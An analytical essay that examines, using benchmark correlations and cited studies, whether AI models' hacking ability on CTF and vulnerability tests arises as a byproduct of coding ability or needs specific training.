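The AI Security Institute has 95 narrow hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, these were the average pass rates on its expert tasks:

| Model | Expert-task score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6 |

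The models came out within about two months of each other. Cyber scores in the seven-model table rise by about 37 points a year, which would add about 6 points in two months. These models' scores differ by up to 23 points, so release date can explain only a small part of the spread. The set is also balanced, with one stronger and one weaker model from each company. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 19 points, and Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.7 by 20.

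No one seems to have published coding scores for all four models under the same conditions, so the matching correlation can't be calculated. Scores from separate reports give only a hint. Kaliaperumal lists GPT-5.5 at 85.1% on SWE-bench Verified, as reported by OpenAI, and Mythos Preview at 93.9%. On those figures, Mythos Preview is better at coding but very slightly worse at hacking, though differences in harness or noise could easily reverse either order.

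The hacking scores are probably very noisy. All four are multiples of 1/105 (75, 72, 55 and 51 out of 105), which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, the choice of tasks could give each score a standard error as high as 10 or 11 points, although the models share some of that error.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro provides a substitute, with different models. CAISI ran four recent models in one harness, with a fixed token budget for each test. The hacking test has 285 difficult CTF tasks. In PortBench, a private coding test, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

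| Model | Hard CTF tasks (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 (estimated) | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | 73 | 41 |

The Pearson correlation between hacking and coding scores is 0.93 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.99 with PortBench. With four models, the standard error of the Fisher-transformed correlation is 1/√(4 − 3) = 1, so a correlation must exceed 0.96 for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. The interval is −0.32 to nearly 1 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.52 to nearly 1 for PortBench, so the correlation is significant only for PortBench.

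DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber score is also only an estimate, which CAISI made from a subset of the tasks using a statistical model that gives each AI model a single level of ability. If CAISI also fitted that statistical model to the coding results, the correlation would be partly circular. Excluding DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves only three models, and three models will rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six by chance.

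Models with matching release dates can still differ in other ways. GPT-5.4 mini is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5.5, so it would probably do worse at both hacking and coding even if neither skill contributed to the other. The four models the AI Security Institute tested would provide better evidence, because each company's two models could be compared. But that gives only two comparisons, and if the skills were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the model with the higher cyber score also had the higher coding score at both companies.

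## What a sound correlation would mean, and which evidence separates the explanations

Suppose one tester ran forty models under a single protocol, on tasks of suitable difficulty, and found a date-adjusted correlation of 0.60 between coding and hacking scores. The 95% interval would run from 0.35 to 0.77, so chance would be unlikely to explain the correlation. At least four processes could still have produced it, and the effect of improving a model's coding on its hacking skill would depend on which process was responsible.

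### Four explanations

The two scores may depend on one underlying ability. A model that reasons better, or loses track of a long task less often, would then do better at both repairing software and breaking into it. This explanation is the closest of the four to the byproduct claim.

Shared inputs, such as computing power or practice at using tools over many steps, could also raise both scores even if coding skill contributed nothing to hacking. To produce a correlation of 0.60 on their own, these inputs would have to explain 60% of the variance that remains in each score after accounting for date.

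Developers may instead work on each skill separately, with one team preparing coding exercises and another preparing hacking exercises. Doing both over the same years is enough to make both scores rise. A correlation would remain after adjusting for date only if developers who do more of one kind of work also do more of the other.

Finally, developers may train models for the tests themselves, using tasks that resemble those in the benchmarks. If half of the models had this training for both tests and the skills were otherwise unrelated, the training would have to raise each score by about 2.4 standard deviations to produce a correlation of 0.60. That is a large effect, but a smaller one could account for part of the correlation.

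These explanations can all be partly true. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | If a developer trains a model only on coding | If testers use new, unfamiliar tests | If models have equal compute and agent practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Hacking improves too | The correlation remains | The correlation remains if ability still varies |
| Shared inputs | Hacking improves only as far as the training teaches general agent skills | The correlation remains | The correlation disappears |
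| Separate work on each skill | Hacking barely changes | The correlation remains | The correlation remains if developers differ in effort |
| Training aimed at the tests | Hacking barely changes | The correlation shrinks | The correlation remains on the familiar tests |

### Deep and contingent capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws a similar distinction between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and each needs its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities and every score still rises.

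AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Leaving hacking exercises out of a model's training would therefore give real protection only in the contingent world. But as Epoch points out, benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so a high correlation between coding and hacking scores is poor evidence for either.

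Epoch looked for differences with a principal component analysis, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the data look somewhat more orderly than they are. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so it works as a measure of general capability.

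The second component, which captures the largest share of the remaining variance, was only borderline significant compared with components from random data. It gave high weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude". Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

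### Why differences between developers are more informative

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported the same contrast using subject-specific versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In most generations, Claude models had a higher index for software engineering than their general index would predict, and a lower one for mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

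A lasting difference of this kind is better evidence about whether we are in the deep or the contingent world than the common rise in scores. Suppose someone considers the two worlds equally likely and gives a common rise a 95% chance in both. Observing the rise leaves the odds at one to one. Suppose they also give a lasting profile like Claude's a 20% chance in the deep world, where it would have to come from quirks of the tests, and a 60% chance in the contingent world. Observing the profile then moves the odds to three to one for the contingent world. These probabilities are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the rise is equally likely under two explanations and the profile is more likely under one of them.

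Epoch treats the profile as weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that spending would also make sense if the training improved other skills.

Neither analysis compares coding with hacking. Claude models are unusually good at software engineering, so if coding skill produces hacking skill, their Cyber ECIs should be higher than their general ECIs. Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend is compatible with this. A more decisive case would be a developer whose models were repeatedly strong at coding but weak at hacking relative to their general ability, provided the developer had not deliberately suppressed the hacking skill.

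### What preparation for a test does to scores

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examined how much of the apparent progress in language models comes from practising the kind of task in a benchmark. This practice, which they call "training on the test task", is legitimate, unlike memorising the benchmark's questions.

They took 53 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. At equal training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on the knowledge test MMLU and 17 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K. After they trained every model on the same task-specific examples, the gaps shrank to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 points on GSM8K.

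They also tested this explanation by splitting the older models at random and training half of them on the test tasks. This created gaps of 9 and 19 points, similar to those between old and new models. Giving all the models the same further training removed these gaps too. So a score can rise with release date because developers have started to prepare for a type of question, and two tests that gain from preparation at the same time will correlate.

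Preparation can also lower a correlation, if some models have practised for one test and some for another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving each model the same training for each benchmark. The mean Kendall correlation between rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.74. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 87% after. Agreement improved for 95% of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

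The first principal component explained 69% of the variance before the equal training and 85% after it, which suggests that uneven preparation hides much of what models have in common. In both cases the component closely followed the compute used to train the models, so shared inputs explain the result as well as a single underlying ability does.

All 61 models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and neither paper tested hacking. Outsiders usually can't retrain the leading closed models to repeat the experiment, so new private tests are a more practical way to check those models for preparation.

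### Whether tests of one skill agree with each other

If coding and hacking are different skills, scores on two coding tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a hacking test. Psychologists have used this kind of comparison since the 1950s to check whether a test measures what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format.

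Rankings on capability benchmarks that test different concepts often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks that test the same concept, except for summarisation. Epoch AI's collection had shown a modest difference between same-concept and different-concept pairs.

Desai and colleagues also analysed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once using a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate score for each. They measured the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since the improvement was 0.062 between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of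 refusing harmless ones.

Benchmarks that used a language model as judge resembled each other more than benchmarks that shared a concept, which suggests that the way a test is scored can matter more than its subject. The coding test SWE-bench Verified and the hacking test Cybench both give a model a command line and check the result automatically, so part of their correlation may reflect skill at working in that setting.

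The benchmarks Desai and colleagues used were all single-turn tasks, so they don't include the multi-step work that most coding and hacking tests require. They also note that they did not account for a dominant general ability, which could make different skills look inseparable. To apply their method here, a tester would need the same models' scores on several coding tests and several hacking tests, in more than one format.

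The hacking tests would have to involve actual hacking. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested models on security quizzes, CTFs, and exercises in attacking and defending machines. Models scored 70% to 89% on knowledge but mostly 20% to 50% on execution, from which they conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend.

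The difference in averages is weak support, since the quizzes may be easier. A comparison between models is more convincing. The open model Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 scored 88% and 87% on CyberMetric, a quiz of several thousand questions, but 10% and 28% on Cybench tasks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, whose models were also tested, but neither model in this comparison is one of them. A correlation between coding and a security quiz would therefore be weak evidence that coding skill produces the ability to break into software.

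### The earlier case of safety benchmarks

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) drew a similar inference about AI safety in *Safetywashing*, where they asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of their results on 12 general benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance. They computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. They regarded correlations below 0.40 as low, and compared the rest with the average of 0.675 among the capability benchmarks. MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. They take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark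 "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

For MT-Bench, the approximate Fisher interval runs from 0.57 to 0.90, so its true correlation may be no higher than is typical for capability tests. MT-Bench also correlated at 0.80 with training compute across the 21 models with known or estimated compute. Larger training runs could therefore have raised both scores without either property being part of the other.

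A high correlation between coding and hacking scores means that a rising hacking score alone is poor evidence of special training in hacking. Similarly, if a safety score usually rises with capability, its rise alone is poor evidence that a developer did special work on safety. But the correlation between coding and hacking isn't evidence that no special training in hacking took place.

### Training on coding alone

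An experiment could separate the explanations more directly. A researcher would train four copies of one model, each with the same amount of compute. One copy would train on programming tasks, one on hacking tasks, one on multi-step tasks unrelated to software, and one on ordinary text. The researcher would test each copy on coding and hacking before and after training.

Suppose the hacking score rises by 8 points after training on programming tasks, 20 after training on hacking tasks and 2 after training on ordinary text. Any extra training would bring those 2 points, so the gain from coding practice is 6 points and the gain from hacking practice is 18, three times as much. If training on the unrelated multi-step tasks raises the hacking score by 7 points, general practice as an agent explains about 5 of the 6 points, and coding itself adds only about one.

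In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran part of such an experiment. They tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models trained for software repair, on 323 CTF tasks. They then trained these and other models on 9,464 simulated hacking sessions, which a language model had written from published CTF solutions, and retested them. The table compares the repair models with general-purpose models of the same size.

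| Model | CTF tasks solved before hacking practice (%) | After hacking practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the scores before practice that debugging skill does not transfer to hacking. The smaller repair model solved nothing because it failed to follow basic instructions, a failure they attribute to overfitting.

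The scores after practice suggest instead that the repair training had hidden the models' ability to hack without destroying it, much as uneven preparation hid similarities between models in the equal-training study. Once all the models had the same hacking practice, the gaps nearly closed. The remaining 1.6-point gap between the larger models is well within the standard error of about 3.5 points. The repair training also gave them no visible advantage, which counts against the idea that any kind of coding practice improves hacking.

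The comparison has a flaw, because the repair models were built from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code, rather than from the general-purpose models they are compared with. As with the models tested on CyberGym, practice on one type of repair is also narrower than the broad improvement behind the byproduct claim.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also says that training focused on code does not transfer well to security tasks. It cites Zhuo and colleagues in the same passage, so its statement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

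### Comparing a model with its hacking-trained version

In the same study, hacking practice raised the hacking score of the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B from 22.0% to 33.4%. The practice consisted of two passes through 9,464 sessions, probably too little to improve the model's general ability, so training on hacking alone can raise hacking scores considerably. Testing the model's coding before and after the practice would help explain the gain, since coding should also improve if the practice strengthened an underlying ability, but stay about the same if it taught only hacking.

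Anthropic has released models that differ in their hacking training, although not as controlled experiments. When it introduced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The model's coding still improved, with a SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3%, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 73.8%, a difference small enough to be noise.

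Coding scores can rise by 11 points while a hacking score stays level, at least on two imperfect benchmarks. But this doesn't refute the byproduct claim. If Anthropic had to suppress hacking skill to keep the score level, better coding might otherwise have raised it. CyberGym scores may also be too close to the ceiling to show an improvement.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a closer test because Anthropic says it left hacking exercises out of its training. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's hacking performance rose anyway, which Anthropic attributes to broader improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports gains in several aspects of agentic coding. Anthropic similarly says that the hacking skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

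In tests using software from OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for bugs in open-source programs, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as often as Claude Mythos 5 (79.4% of the time, compared with 80%). But it turned its findings into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reports for it.

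General ability doesn't obviously explain a gap that large. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) says that Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5, the restricted public version of Mythos 5, on eight of 13 benchmarks. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes Opus 5's weakness at chaining exploits partly to the missing hacking exercises. If that is right, models get better at finding flaws largely through general improvement but need specific practice to exploit them.

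The two models may also differ in size and in other parts of their training, so the missing exercises are only one possible cause. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of one model, trained identically except for the hacking exercises, but only a developer can make that comparison.

### Predicting a hacking score before the test

Outsiders can test whether coding scores predict hacking scores. Before anyone runs a new model on a hacking benchmark, an analyst would publish two forecasts of its score, one from the release date alone and one from the date and the coding score together. After enough models, the forecasts' mean squared errors show how much the coding score adds:

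improvement = 1 − (error using date and coding) / (error using date alone)

With many models and a stable linear relationship, the squared prediction error falls by a fraction equal to the square of the date-adjusted correlation. A correlation of 0.60 would reduce the squared error by 36%, but the typical error in percentage points by only 20%.

CAISI's seven models can illustrate the method, although their scores are already known. Lines fitted to the first six give these forecasts for Kimi K2 Thinking's score on Cybench:

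| Forecast based on | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date alone | 70 | 40 |
| Coding score alone | 50 | 40 |
| Date and coding score | 63 | 40 |
| Average of the six earlier models | 44 | 40 |

Predicting from the date and the coding score, rather than the date alone, reduces the squared error by 40%. But the average of the earlier models' scores gives the smallest error, so a coding score should also have to beat that average. This is only one forecast, so the ranking of the methods could easily be luck.

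If coding scores forecast hacking scores well, they would be useful as a warning, but this wouldn't show why the forecasts work, because shared inputs would also make the two scores move together. A new private hacking test would at least show whether the forecasts depend on preparation for familiar tests. Epoch AI proposes a similar check for general capability, using an unusual benchmark absent from training data. It says this is difficult because outsiders don't know what models were trained on, and so can't tell what would be unusual for them.

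Forecasts would be most informative for a model like Opus 5, whose developer has said it left hacking exercises out of training. If earlier models were trained on such exercises and the new one scored well below its forecast, that would suggest the earlier models' hacking scores had depended on the exercises. If it scored as forecast, the exercises probably added little beyond general improvement.
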